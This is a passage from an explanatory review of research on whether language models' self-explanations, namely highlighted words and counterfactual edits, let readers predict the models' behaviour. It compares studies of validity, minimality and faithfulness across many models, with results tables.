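| Stays the same | Stay the same | The edit was too weak |

The second row still needs random edits and repeated runs to support it, because an unstable model would also end up there.

### Predicting answers to other inputs

The validity test checks only one new input, which the explanation supplies. A user often wants to predict how the model would treat other inputs, such as next month's reviews. Researchers call an explanation's ability to support such predictions counterfactual simulatability. Here "counterfactual" describes the new inputs, not the explanation, which can be of any kind.

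*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example. A model answers "yes" when asked whether dolphins swim, and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would infer that it will also answer "yes" when asked whether starfish swim. If it answers "no", the explanation misled the reader about the model, even though the first answer was correct.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) measures an explanation's precision and generality. A person sees an input, the model's answer and its explanation, then either infers what the model would answer to a new input x′ or decides that the explanation doesn't settle it. Precision is how often the inferred answers match the model's actual answers. Generality reflects how wide a range of inputs the explanation lets the person make inferences about.

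An edit can do well on validity and badly on simulatability. A complete rewrite of a review may flip the label every time, but a reader who has seen the rewrite still can't predict the label of a mixed review. Conversely, if the lender's threshold were £45,000 and the model proposed an income of £44,000, the edit would fail the validity test but give the applicant a good idea of the income required.

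Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested simulatability with both people and language models as readers. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B answered questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The models explained their answers either with a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning written before the answer, or with a post-hoc explanation, which is a justification written afterwards. Hong and Roth did not test highlighted words or edited inputs, so their results are only indirect evidence about either.

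Each question had seven follow-ups. Language models wrote three freely, and the other four came from controlled changes, such as replacing a key term with a related one, swapping "all" for "some", or adding a relevant fact. In the first phase, the reader saw the question, the model's answer and a follow-up, and predicted how the model would answer the follow-up. In the second phase, the reader also saw the explanation. The rise in accuracy between the phases measures how much the explanation helped.

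When language models acted as readers, the gains were large:

| Reader | Gain from chain-of-thought | Gain from post-hoc explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 30.2 points | 31.5 points |
| Stronger model | 14.9 points | 15.6 points |

The stronger reader gained less partly because it already predicted better without help. In the first phase, the weaker reader was right only 40.5% of the time on follow-ups with an added fact, which is worse than a coin toss. Hong and Roth also record how often the readers guessed, so the low figure may include many cases in which the reader gave no guess. If so, some of the gain came from answering more often.

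The explanations also made these readers less likely to assume that the model would repeat its first answer. With GPT-4's explanations, this tendency fell most when the first answer was wrong, by 20 to 30 points on the freely written follow-ups. On the controlled follow-ups, it fell by at most 15 points and in one case rose slightly.

People gained much less. In a study of 50 GPT-4 answers with seven follow-ups each, the accuracy of 28 volunteers rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their predictions also matched those of the language-model reader only about 60% of the time, so the large gains in the table are poor evidence of how much the same explanations would help people.

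The volunteers' comments help explain the small gain. The volunteers did well when the explanation stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up. They struggled when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation hadn't mentioned, and some abandoned a correct guess because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. One volunteer had read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly inferred from it how the model would answer about police officers.

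A second paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), comes closer to extractive explanations. It had three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer questions about Wikipedia passages, and had GPT-5-mini predict their answers to other questions about the same passage. Some of the explanations named the most important part of the passage, which a perturbation method had selected rather than the model itself. Naming the top sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 points, while naming the top word changed it by at most about one point in either direction. A single word evidently gives a reader too little context to generalise from. Chain-of-thought explanations helped most, raising the share by 18 to 24 points, while post-hoc explanations raised it by only 3 to 4 points.

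Competence at the task can also inflate these gains, because a chain of thought may help the reader by stating facts about the passage that any model would use. To check this, Hong and Roth used one model's chain of thought to predict the other models' answers. Llama's chain of thought raised prediction accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama itself and by an average of 18.2 points for the other models, so about three quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama.

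Mayne and colleagues ran a stricter version of this control in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer, and used a reader from a third family. The model's own explanations helped the reader more in every family they tested, even when the other model was stronger. This is some evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. However, the study used general self-explanations and did not directly test whether a model's own edits flip its answers more often than another model's edits do.

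## Why models misjudge which small edits change their answers

A re-query can't show whether a smaller edit would also have changed the answer. To find out, Mayne and colleagues (September 2025) used tasks with so few possible inputs that they could submit every one and locate each model's decision boundary.

### Three tasks with a known boundary

In the first task, the model had to predict whether an American earned more than $50,000 in 2018, given only the person's age and education. The 80 ages and 24 levels of education make 1,920 possible people. The second task was to predict whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, given its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600 possible houses). The third was to predict whether a patient had heart disease, given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936 possible patients).

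Mayne and colleagues ran every input through each model and stored the answers. For any input, they could then look up the nearest one that got the other answer, and check whether an edit the model proposed would change its answer. The model's accuracy about real incomes or houses didn't matter, because a counterfactual explanation is a claim about the model.

The experiment covered seven models, none released after April 2025, and made two separate requests for each input. One asked for any edit that would change the answer. The other asked for the smallest such edit, explained how to measure distance, and told the model to land "just the other side of your internal decision boundary". Each cell below gives the validity (%) when any edit would do, followed by the validity when the model had to find the smallest.

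| Model | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 99 / 50 | 100 / 15 | 100 / 32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 / 15 | 100 / 10 | 100 / 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 89 / 11 | 92 / 13 | 94 / 34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 70B | 93 / 10 | 78 / 21 | 91 / 25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 / 67 | 100 / 18 | 100 / 23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99 / 52 | 100 / 19 | 100 / 19 |
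| o3 | 100 / 50 | 100 / 40 | 100 / 32 |

On the income task, average validity fell from 97.14% to 36.30%. On the other two tasks, it started about as high and fell further, to 20% for house prices and 27% for heart disease.

The high figures for the first request are less impressive because the edits were larger than necessary. Mayne and colleagues measured how much farther each valid edit was from the original than the smallest edit that would have worked. A score of 1 would mean overshooting by the full span of the data. OpenAI's o3, whose edits always worked, had average scores of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. On the income task, an overshoot of 0.16 is equivalent to changing someone's age by about 26 years more than necessary.

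When o3 had to edit a house's description so that it would classify the house as expensive, 46% of its answers were the largest house in the data, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. This edit works as long as the model classifies at least one house as expensive, so the user learns almost nothing about where the threshold lies.

When asked for the smallest edit, models usually changed too little. The edits that did work landed very close to the boundary. o3 overshot by an average of only 0.01 to 0.02, but that average excludes the failed edits. Suppose a model always changes the floor area by one step of 500 square feet, regardless of where its boundary is. It will fail on most houses but succeed on those already next to the boundary, so its successful edits will look very precise. Mayne and colleagues explain the low overshoot this way.

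The share of edits that were exactly the smallest possible rose from 2.89% with the first request to 14.9% with the second, averaged over all models and tasks. About 28% of the edits in response to the second request were valid, so more than half of the valid ones were the smallest possible. A model that always took one small step could produce this pattern too.

No model produced edits that were both reliably valid and close to minimal on any task. Mayne and colleagues call this a trade-off between validity and minimality, and it persisted through several changes to the experiment, most of which they tried only on Llama 3.3 70B. Twenty rewordings of each request made little difference on the house-price task. Three other measures of distance gave validity of 12–13% for the smallest edit, compared with 15% for the usual measure. (The paper describes this as a test on house prices, but its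 figures for the usual measure match the income results exactly, so it was probably run on the income task.) The trade-off also remained when they raised the temperature to 1 for all the models, which made the outputs more random.

### Three possible causes

An unstable boundary can't explain most of Llama 3.3 70B's failures on the income task. If a model's answers change whenever someone rewords the question, even a well-chosen edit may not work. To test this, Mayne and colleagues had o3 write 50 versions of the income question, then gave them all to Llama. Llama's answers were stable except in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the edits that had originally failed also failed under all 50 versions. Even if we count the rest as successes, Llama's validity rises only from 15% to just under 23%. Mayne and colleagues did not repeat the test on the other models or tasks.

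Difficulty calculating distances may have hurt four of the seven models, but it can't explain why o3 and the two DeepSeek models misjudged their edits. Mayne and colleagues gave each model a house and four others chosen at random, and asked which of the four was closest. Over 1,000 trials, o3 scored 100%, the DeepSeek models scored about 99% and almost 100%, and the other four scored 58–72%, compared with 25% for guessing. Even a model that can calculate the size of an edit may not be able to predict whether the edit will change its answer. The smaller DeepSeek model was nearly perfect at comparing distances, yet only 11% of its smallest edits on the income task worked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the closest house only 71% of the time but had the highest validity on the income task, at 67%.

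The remaining explanation is that models fail to predict their own answers. Evidence that they don't try to comes from 30 reasoning traces, the text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. Mayne and colleagues chose the traces at random from those the larger DeepSeek model produced on a single task about house prices. The model's reasoning reflected the need for a small edit, but it did not explicitly predict what the model would answer. The model relied on general ideas, such as that more bathrooms mean a higher price, and often described the boundary as if it belonged to another model that it couldn't inspect.

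They then told the same model to predict its own answers. The prompt set out six steps: propose an edit, imagine seeing it in a new conversation and predict the answer, check whether that answer differs from the original, make the edit larger or smaller accordingly, repeat this for at least five candidates, and choose the smallest edit that should change the answer. Validity rose only from 21.44% to 23.34%, and the average overshoot grew from 0.025 to 0.033.

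One of these traces shows how the method can go wrong. The model started with a house of 10,000 square feet and compared four one-step changes. It correctly identified removing 500 square feet as the smallest, although it did not average over the four features. It then predicted that this change would bring the price below $1.5 million because area matters a lot. The importance of area is a reason to expect a lower price, but it doesn't show that the price would fall below the threshold.

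Making the model try hardly helped, so a failure to try can't be the whole explanation. Mayne and colleagues noticed that the model's self-predictions were often wrong, but did not measure how often. One possible reason, though only a guess, is that the conversation already contains the first answer, the target answer and a request to reach the target when the model makes its prediction. Any of these could bias it, and the model can't start a new conversation in the middle of its reasoning to avoid them. A reasoning trace may also leave out part of what the model computes.

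Teofili and colleagues argue instead that models fail because they can't reliably carry out a systematic procedure for finding edits. When matching database records, Llama 3.1 8B sometimes altered both records at once, entered wrong values, or changed every conflicting field when it should have changed one. This explanation may well be true of a small model, but it fits the DeepSeek result less well, because Mayne and colleagues report that the model followed the six steps and still failed.

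### Why self-prediction might be weak

Mayne and colleagues point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would answer in a separate conversation, just as it doesn't reward faithful explanations. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar argument, and adds that people have plenty of experience of their own behaviour, whereas a language model doesn't learn from its past behaviour once training ends. These arguments make poor self-prediction unsurprising but don't prove it, since models often acquire abilities that nobody trained for directly.

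*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work by Laine and colleagues, who found that models including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were fairly good at predicting their own outputs. But when two decision rules fitted a situation equally well, the models were barely better than chance at predicting which one they would use. Finding a decision boundary seems closer to this second task, because general knowledge doesn't settle the answer.

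Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the smallest-edit test on models released in 2026. The nearest evidence is a broader test of self-prediction in *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026). It covered nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and ran those three both with and without reasoning. One of its nine evaluations measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back, for each of many academic subjects, and then asked the model to predict these rates.

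Averaged over all the evaluations, the model's predictions of its own behaviour had a correlation of 0.04 with its measured behaviour when it saw just a description of the situation, and 0.24 when it saw the exact test questions. But when Blandfort and Pawar gave it those questions and asked about "capable AI agents in general", its answers predicted its own behaviour about equally well, with a correlation of 0.28. The newest models were no better at identifying what set them apart.

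These predictions are about rates across many inputs rather than the effect of one edit, but the pattern resembles the DeepSeek traces. The DeepSeek model relied on general knowledge of house prices when it should have predicted its own answer, and these models seem to have relied on general knowledge of AI assistants.

Some evidence suggests that models contain private information about their own behaviour, but any measured benefit is small. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations achieved 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more of the possible improvement in a reader's predictions than other models' explanations did. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no such advantage in a different test, reported in *Would this change your answer?*. They trained two small models to predict whether a given change to a prompt would alter their behaviour.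 Each model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did after training on the same data.

Models can also overlook a change that does alter their answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* includes a dilemma in which a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A reader who believed the explanation would have expected the swap to make no difference.

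### Whether larger models do better

The results so far suggest that more capable models have no great advantage. Kalyvas and colleagues seem to contradict this. They concluded in September 2026 that model size has the strongest influence on the quality of counterfactual explanations. They tested models on film reviews and on e-SNLI, a set of natural language inference sentence pairs in which annotators marked the evidence. They reduced both tasks to two labels and counted how often a model's edit flipped that model's answer.

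In the sample prompt for the second task, the model has to say whether "A dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field" follows from "An animal is running outside". The model answers yes, changes the second sentence to "A cat is running outside", and then answers no. Its first answer is wrong, since the animal might not be a dog, but the edit still counts as a success because the test compares only the model's two answers.

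The table gives the flip rate (%) for three ways of requesting the edit. "New" means a new conversation, "kept" means the model's original answer stayed in the conversation, and "words first" means the model had to list the key words before editing.

| Model | Reviews: new | Reviews: kept | Reviews: words first | e-SNLI: new | e-SNLI: kept | e-SNLI: words first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 | 6 | 4 | 22 | 26 | 11 |
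| Llama 3.2 3B | 44 | 48 | 46 | 21 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80 | 97 | 94 | 65 | 61 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82 | 96 | 89 | 87 | 91 | 87 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 17 | 9 | 12 | 53 | 46 | 55 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 22 | 28 | 29 | 55 | 65 | 72 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65 | 75 | 81 | 80 | 87 | 85 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 81 | 86 | 74 | 84 | 92 | 84 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 92 | 94 | 82 | 95 | 96 | 90 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 94 | 85 | 83 | 94 | 95 | 92 |

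The gain averages about 12 percentage points per doubling in model size, but it is much steeper among small models than large ones. In new conversations about film reviews, Llama's flip rate rose by 77 points between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, or about 26 points per doubling, but by less than one point per doubling between 8 billion and 70 billion. Qwen's gains mostly ended at 32 billion. The main exception is Llama on e-SNLI, where it still improved a lot between 8 billion and 70 billion.

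The smallest models may also fail for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. For example, a model that labels nearly every review negative will rarely change its answer, however good its edit is.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The smallest model that Mayne and colleagues tested in 2025 had 27 billion parameters, about the size at which the curves of Kalyvas and colleagues flatten. When Mayne and colleagues accepted any edit that flipped the answer, as Kalyvas and colleagues did, nearly all their models had validity above 85%, which left little room for stronger models to do better. The tasks also differed. A model can usually reverse a film review by replacing complaints with praise, but finding the smallest change to a house that flips the answer requires knowing a numerical threshold.

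The two studies also defined success differently. Mayne and colleagues found no clear advantage for stronger models when only the smallest edit that changed the answer counted. Gemma 2 27B did best on income (31.5%), o3 on house prices (23.9%) and the smaller DeepSeek model on heart disease (19.0%). Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the text an edit preserved, but could not determine the smallest edit that would have worked. This weaker measure had a correlation of only 0.32 with model size, compared with 0.87 for the flip rate. The results are therefore compatible. Up to a point, larger models are better at writing edits that change their answers, but neither study shows that they are better at finding the smallest such edit.

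*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found a similar pattern with general explanations. In the Qwen 3 family, explanations became more useful for predicting the model's behavior as size increased from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend. Mayne and colleagues suggest that size helps only up to a modest level of capability.

### How the request changes the edit

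Kalyvas and colleagues tested 20 combinations of model and task. Keeping the original answer in the conversation gave the best flip rate in 12 of them, though the average advantage was small (65%, compared with 62% for a new conversation). They suggest that seeing its earlier answer helps a model write an edit that changes that answer.

Asking for the key words first made the edits look better. The edits changed about 20% of the text on average, compared with 25% when requested in a new conversation. The share of changes that fell within text that annotators had marked as evidence rose from 40% to 46%.

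Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that this request lowers the flip rate, but their figures support only part of that claim. The flip rate was lower than with the conversation kept in 13 of the 20 combinations, but higher than with a new conversation in 11. It averaged 63%, one point higher than with a new conversation. The clearest drops were among the Qwen models with 14 billion parameters or more, on both tasks and by as much as 11 points. For these models, the prompt produced edits that looked more human but changed the answer less often, possibly because the answer sometimes depended on something the model had left off its list.

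Validity and minimality don't always trade off, although this looks like another case where they do. A smaller edit can also be more effective if the model picks the right words. When Llama 3.1 8B listed the key words in film reviews first, it preserved 86% of the text instead of 70%, and its flip rate rose from 80% to 94%.

### A defence of imperfect edits

Poor edits are less dangerous when users can check them, because a user who runs the check won't be misled. If a model's explanation is that a smaller house would fall below $1.5 million, the user can query the model again with the smaller house and see whether its answer is below that price. Karvonen and colleagues say that being good at their own prediction task is not useful in itself, because anyone with access to the model can just run the edit.

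Re-querying the model with the edited input doesn't catch edits that are too large, such as one that proposes the largest house in the data, and many users won't do it. In an example from Mayne and colleagues, a clinician asks what would make a model rate a 60-year-old man at low risk of heart disease, and the model answers that his blood pressure would have to be 110 instead of 135. A clinician who plans treatment around that figure without re-querying the model will miss an error that the check would have caught.

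Some purposes don't require the smallest edit. An auditor who suspects that a model uses an applicant's sex can change only that field and learn something if the answer changes, without searching for a smaller edit. Someone who wants to satisfy a model's criteria may prefer to overshoot slightly, because the smallest edit lands near the boundary, the only place where Llama's answers to the income question were unstable. A person who relied on that edit could get a different answer if the question were reworded.

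A large overshoot is harder to defend than a small one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models in medicine, warns that an explanation may not be clinically useful if the diagnosis changes only after an implausible or excessive edit. A patient can't act on an edit to their age, and gains little from one that sets every measurement to the healthiest value in the data.

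## The two kinds of explanation tested on the same models

Suppose removing a model's highlighted words lowers the probability of its answer by 0.22 on average, and 80% of its edits flip the answer. We can't use these numbers to decide whether the model is better at highlighting or at editing, because the first is a fall in probability and the second is a share of inputs. We also can't apply the validity test to a highlight, because a highlight doesn't propose a new text. Ranking the two kinds of explanation directly requires a test that applies to both.

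The few studies that have compared extractive and counterfactual explanations on the same models found that neither kind was better overall. Which did better depended on the model, the task and, to a surprising extent, what counted as success.

### Turning an edit into a highlight

In July 2024, Randl and colleagues built a common test for both kinds of explanation by treating each counterfactual edit as a highlight. They compared the edited text with the original and marked the original tokens that the model had changed. They gave the marked tokens equal weight and the rest almost none. They weighted the phrases the model had named and the phrases human annotators had marked in the same way, so that they could run all three through one masking test.

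The researchers masked a fifth of the tokens at a time and asked the model to classify the text again after each step. One run masked the marked tokens first and another masked them last. If the explanation is good, the answer should change early in the first run and late in the second. Tokens with equal weight were masked in random order. For example, if only one token in a 20-token title is marked, the first step of the first run masks that token and three others picked at random.

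This conversion keeps the location of an edit but discards the replacement text. In the toy review "A dull, tedious film with lovely costumes", replacing "dull" with "superb" makes the label positive. The conversion keeps only the mark on "dull", and masking "dull" doesn't change the label because "tedious" is still there. A valid edit can therefore fail the masking test, and an invalid edit can pass it if the model picks the right word but replaces it with something that doesn't change the label.

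The conversion works worse for insertions. If a model turns "The film is dull" into "The film is never dull", it has changed none of the original tokens, so the conversion marks nothing and the masking order is random. Long rewrites also have an unfair advantage over short highlights, because an edit that changes a third of the tokens fills the whole first masking step with tokens the model chose, whereas a short highlight leaves most of that step to be filled at random.

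### Food recalls and film reviews

Randl and colleagues tested the 2-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 1.1, and Llama 3 8B. The models sorted 200 titles of food recalls into six classes and labelled 200 excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. The excerpts were one to three sentences long, and each contained at least one phrase that annotators had marked.

The table gives each model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) and the validity of its edits. Similarity is 1 if the edit is identical to the original. The averages include only edits that changed the answer.

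| Task | Model | F1 score | Validity | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food recalls | Gemma 2B | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| Food recalls | Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| Food recalls | Llama 3 8B | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| Film reviews | Gemma 2B | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Film reviews | Gemma 7B | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Film reviews | Llama 3 8B | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The two larger models could nearly always edit a film review to reverse its sentiment, but they failed on most food recalls, even though a change to any of the other five classes counted as a success. Randl and colleagues read the failed edits and found that the models had usually located the important word but edited it in a way that didn't change the class. Llama 3 replaced "salmonella" with "e. coli", which is also a biological hazard. The Gemma models often only added asterisks around the word to make it bold.

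The prompt may be part of the cause, because it didn't name a target class for the version that was meant to flip the model's assessment. Randl and colleagues suggest that naming one would help. The models were also bad at the classification task, with F1 scores of about a third. A model that can't reliably sort recalls into these classes will probably struggle to edit one so that its class changes.

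The same edits scored differently on the masking test. On food recalls, Llama 3's edits scored high although only 29% were valid. Replacing "salmonella" with "e. coli" doesn't change the class, but it marks "salmonella", and masking that word removes the evidence. The Gemma models' edits were among the worst explanations on this test, possibly because adding asterisks left the token for "salmonella" unchanged, so the conversion marked nothing useful.

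The ranking of the two kinds also changed between tasks. Gemma 7B's highlights did better than its edits on food recalls but worse on film reviews. Llama 3's edits also beat its highlights on reviews. Edits might be better at capturing evidence spread over a whole text. They might also have done better on reviews because the models could change as much text as they liked, but could highlight only as many phrases as the annotators had marked. Gemma 7B's valid edits to reviews were much less similar to the originals than its valid edits to recalls.

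The models' answers to fully masked texts further limit these comparisons. Gemma 2B labelled every fully masked review negative and every fully masked recall "biological". About 30% of the recall titles already had that label before masking, so no explanation could have changed the final answer for them. Gemma 7B labelled 92% of masked recalls "foreign bodies". Llama 3 said that the text was missing for 83% of masked recalls but only 19% of masked reviews. Whether an answer changes therefore depends partly on which label a model gives when the text is fully masked.

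### Highlights as learned guesses

The annotators' highlights did about as well as the models' own on food recalls, and on film reviews they were among the best explanations for the two larger models. The annotators knew nothing about Gemma or Llama, so a highlight can pass the masking test without containing information about the model.

Randl and colleagues also compared the highlights with three explanations that they computed using the models' gradients. On food recalls, the highlights correlated with one of the three in every model, and with a second in Llama 3. On film reviews, where people have to infer what isn't stated, the highlights correlated with none of them. Randl and colleagues argue that the agreement on recalls is indirect. If "salmonella" obviously decides the class, a method that inspects the model will find it, and so will a model that repeats what a person would say.

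From this they conclude that an extractive explanation is the model's most probable explanation given its training data, and that it passes faithfulness tests by imitating human judgement. This fits the argument that training rewards explanations people would write. But the experiment can't rule out self-knowledge, because a model that classified recalls by the words people use, and reported this accurately, would produce the same highlights. To distinguish imitation from self-knowledge, a tester needs cases where the model relies on something people wouldn't, such as the name of the director Harlan Voss in the invented example.

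The same doubt applies to edits, and Randl and colleagues accept that a valid edit doesn't necessarily explain a model's internal processes. They still recommend edits as an alternative to LIME and SHAP, because a user can check an edit by running it through the model. This reason holds even if edits don't come from a more reliable source than highlights.

On the film reviews, the human highlights and the models' edits were the two best explanations for the larger models, but they were not correlated with each other. On food recalls, a gradient method that estimates what change to the input would produce a given change in the output did as well as the highlights without consistently marking the same words. Evidently, explanations that mark different words can pass the same test. This is expected when the evidence is spread out and several sets of words are enough to change the answer.

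Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, extended the comparison to three tasks and to models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Both kinds of explanation still largely agreed with human judgement but failed to describe the models' decisions fully and accurately. The edits still did not always change the model's prediction, so the failures found in 2024 weren't confined to the three small models. *Mind the Gap* again treats the model's highlights as guesses at an explanation, and finds edits more useful, provided someone generates several and keeps one that changes the prediction.

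### Counting passes and failures

In January 2024, Madsen and colleagues had instead given every explanation a pass or a fail, which appears to put edits, word lists and redactions on a single scale. An edit passed if the model gave the requested answer to the edited text. A list or a redaction passed if the model could no longer classify the text once the important words were masked.

They tested five models from 2023, namely Llama 2 (7 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral 7B, on four tasks:

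- labelling film reviews as positive or negative (IMDB, 25,000 test examples)
- answering questions about where people are, after reading a few simple sentences (bAbI, 1,000 examples)
- answering multiple-choice questions about short stories (MCTest, 600 examples)
- deciding whether one sentence follows from another text (RTE, 277 examples)

The results show how little one can generalise from a single model or task:

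| Task | Edits | Word lists | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Llama 2 and Mistral did well | Mistral did far better than any other model | Falcon 40B did much better than the others |
| Locations | No model was consistently good | Llama 2 70B did well | Llama 2 70B did well, and Falcon 7B beat Falcon 40B |
| Stories | No model was consistently good | Llama 2 70B did badly | Falcon 40B did much better than the others |
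| Inference | No model was consistently good | Llama 2 70B did well | Llama 2 70B did well |

On film reviews, edits were the best kind of explanation for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and redactions for Falcon 40B. A researcher who tested only one of these models could have reached any of these three conclusions, depending on the model. The task mattered as much as the model. Llama 2 70B's edits were good only on film reviews, and its word lists only on the location and inference tasks.

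Madsen and colleagues suggest that the location task is easy for word lists because only two words matter, a person and a place. Suppose the text is "Mary went to the kitchen. John went to the garden" and the question is where Mary is. Masking "Mary" and "kitchen" makes the question unanswerable. Changing "kitchen" to "office" changes the answer, so editing ought to be easy too, and it's surprising that no model did it consistently.

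All five models are now old, and among them the larger ones generally did better, except for Falcon. The results are mainly useful for showing that one experiment is not enough to rank the two kinds of explanation.

The pass rates are also less comparable than they look. A list passes only if the model answers that it can't classify the masked text, and models differ in how readily they do this. A model that labeled most fully masked reviews, as Llama 3 did for Randl and colleagues, would fail on most reviews here even if its lists contained every word. Allowing the answer "unknown" probably reduces the problem, but a model that gives this answer more readily would still pass more often with the same lists. Edits don't have this problem, because they leave the model a complete text to classify.

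The test for edits is also lenient in that it allows edits of any size. In one example, a reviewer calls a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly awful, and complains that it seems to be set in America and that Kelly has an Irish accent. Madsen and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B to make the sentiment positive with as few edits as possible. It wrote a new review that excuses the accent as artistic licence, praises the film's "wild west atmosphere" and calls it a must-see.

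When the researchers asked for the opposite sentiment without naming it, the model kept the review's structure but reversed nearly everything else. The story became unimportant to Australians, and Kelly became an Irishman with an Australian accent. Both versions passed because the model labelled them positive. Neither shows whether the accent, the setting or just the word "awful" had produced the negative label.

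Word lists and redactions had similar results overall, and nearly identical results for Llama 2 70B. Madsen and colleagues take this as evidence that masking the listed words doesn't confuse the models. They reason that redacted text should be familiar to a model because the model wrote it, so if masking the listed words were confusing, the word lists would have had different results from the redactions. This is only weak evidence, because both kinds of masked text contain the same redaction marker, and a marker that confused a model would affect both.

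The models are also harder to compare with each other because each explained a different set of inputs. Madsen and colleagues dropped every input that a model had misclassified, and accuracy varied a lot. The inference task had only 277 examples before they dropped any.

### Newer models on record matching

Teofili and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, along with Llama 3.1 8B. The models decided whether two database records described the same thing, such as a camera, watch, beer or restaurant. The records came from ten datasets. Three were invented for the study, so the models could not have seen them in training.

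For example, one record might describe a Nikon D850 and the other a Nikon D750. The model would label them a non-match, give high scores to "D850" and "D750", and propose changing "D850" to "D750" to make them match. Teofili and colleagues asked for explanations both at field level, where the model scored and edited whole values such as the camera's full name, and at word level, where it scored and edited single words.

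Teofili and colleagues used three prompts: a plain one, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with ten worked examples. If the explanations reflected something fixed about how the model had matched the records, they should have changed little from prompt to prompt. The researchers compared the scores across prompts using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. They compared the edits by how similar the wording was, with 1 meaning identical.

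To test the scores, they removed the highest-scoring 10% of features, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. After each step they measured the model's F1 score for matching records, then took the area under the curve of these F1 scores. A smaller area is better because it means F1 fell sharply once the important features were gone. They tested the edits by querying the model again.

The table gives the range across the three prompts, averaged over the ten datasets. The agreement figures are for fields, and the other two columns are for words.

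| Model | Agreement of rankings across prompts | Similarity of edits across prompts | Deletion score (lower is better) | Validity of edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.61–0.66 | 0.71–0.76 | 0.13–0.17 | 73–78% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.31–0.37 | 0.56–0.58 | 0.13–0.19 | 75–78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29–0.66 | 0.57–0.75 | 0.20–0.29 | 62–71% |

The two columns use different scales, so the higher scores for the edits don't necessarily mean that they are more stable than the rankings. Two unrelated rankings score about 0, but two edits of the same records share most of their words even if each changes a different one. The edits could therefore disagree a lot and still have a similarity of 0.57.

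Claude's rankings changed much more between prompts than ChatGPT-5's did, yet the words it chose scored about as well on the deletion test. Removing different words can have a similar effect, so a change in ranking doesn't show that either version was wrong. The instability is still bad for users, who see only one ranking and can't know that a reworded question would have produced another.

Validity was about the same for the two larger models. Roughly a quarter of their word-level edits failed to flip the model's own answer. The field-level results are less certain. The published values for ChatGPT-5 and Llama are identical for every dataset and every prompt, so at least one set must be a mistake. The text also gives a range of 63–81% for the field-level averages, while the figure shows 71–83%. Claude's field-level values, which don't duplicate another model's, average 79–83%.

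Every model had trouble with a stress-test dataset whose records each had 105 fields of text. With the plain prompt, Llama's word-level edits changed the answer only 19% of the time. Llama still matched the records fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.83, so a model that can do a task can't necessarily make edits that change the answer.

### Measuring each kind against an outside method

A deletion score of 0.15 and a validity of 75% can't be compared directly, but we can compare how far each falls short of a perturbation method's result on the same model. Teofili and colleagues used three such methods, all designed for matching records. Lemon, a relative of LIME, produces scores. Minun searches for edits that flip the model's answer. CERTA does both by finding another record that would get the opposite answer and copying its values across until the model's answer flips.

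Both kinds of self-explanation did worse than these methods. At word level, the average deletion score for Claude was 0.03 with CERTA and 0.06 with Lemon, compared with 0.13–0.19 for Claude's own explanations. CERTA's edits always worked, and Minun's worked 81–91% of the time on average, depending on the model and level. Some of the published deletion scores for these methods are unreliable, because Llama's field-level values are identical to its word-level values, and Claude's field-level values are identical to ChatGPT-5's word-level values. Claude's word-level values and ChatGPT-5's field-level values are not duplicated, and the latter show a similar gap.

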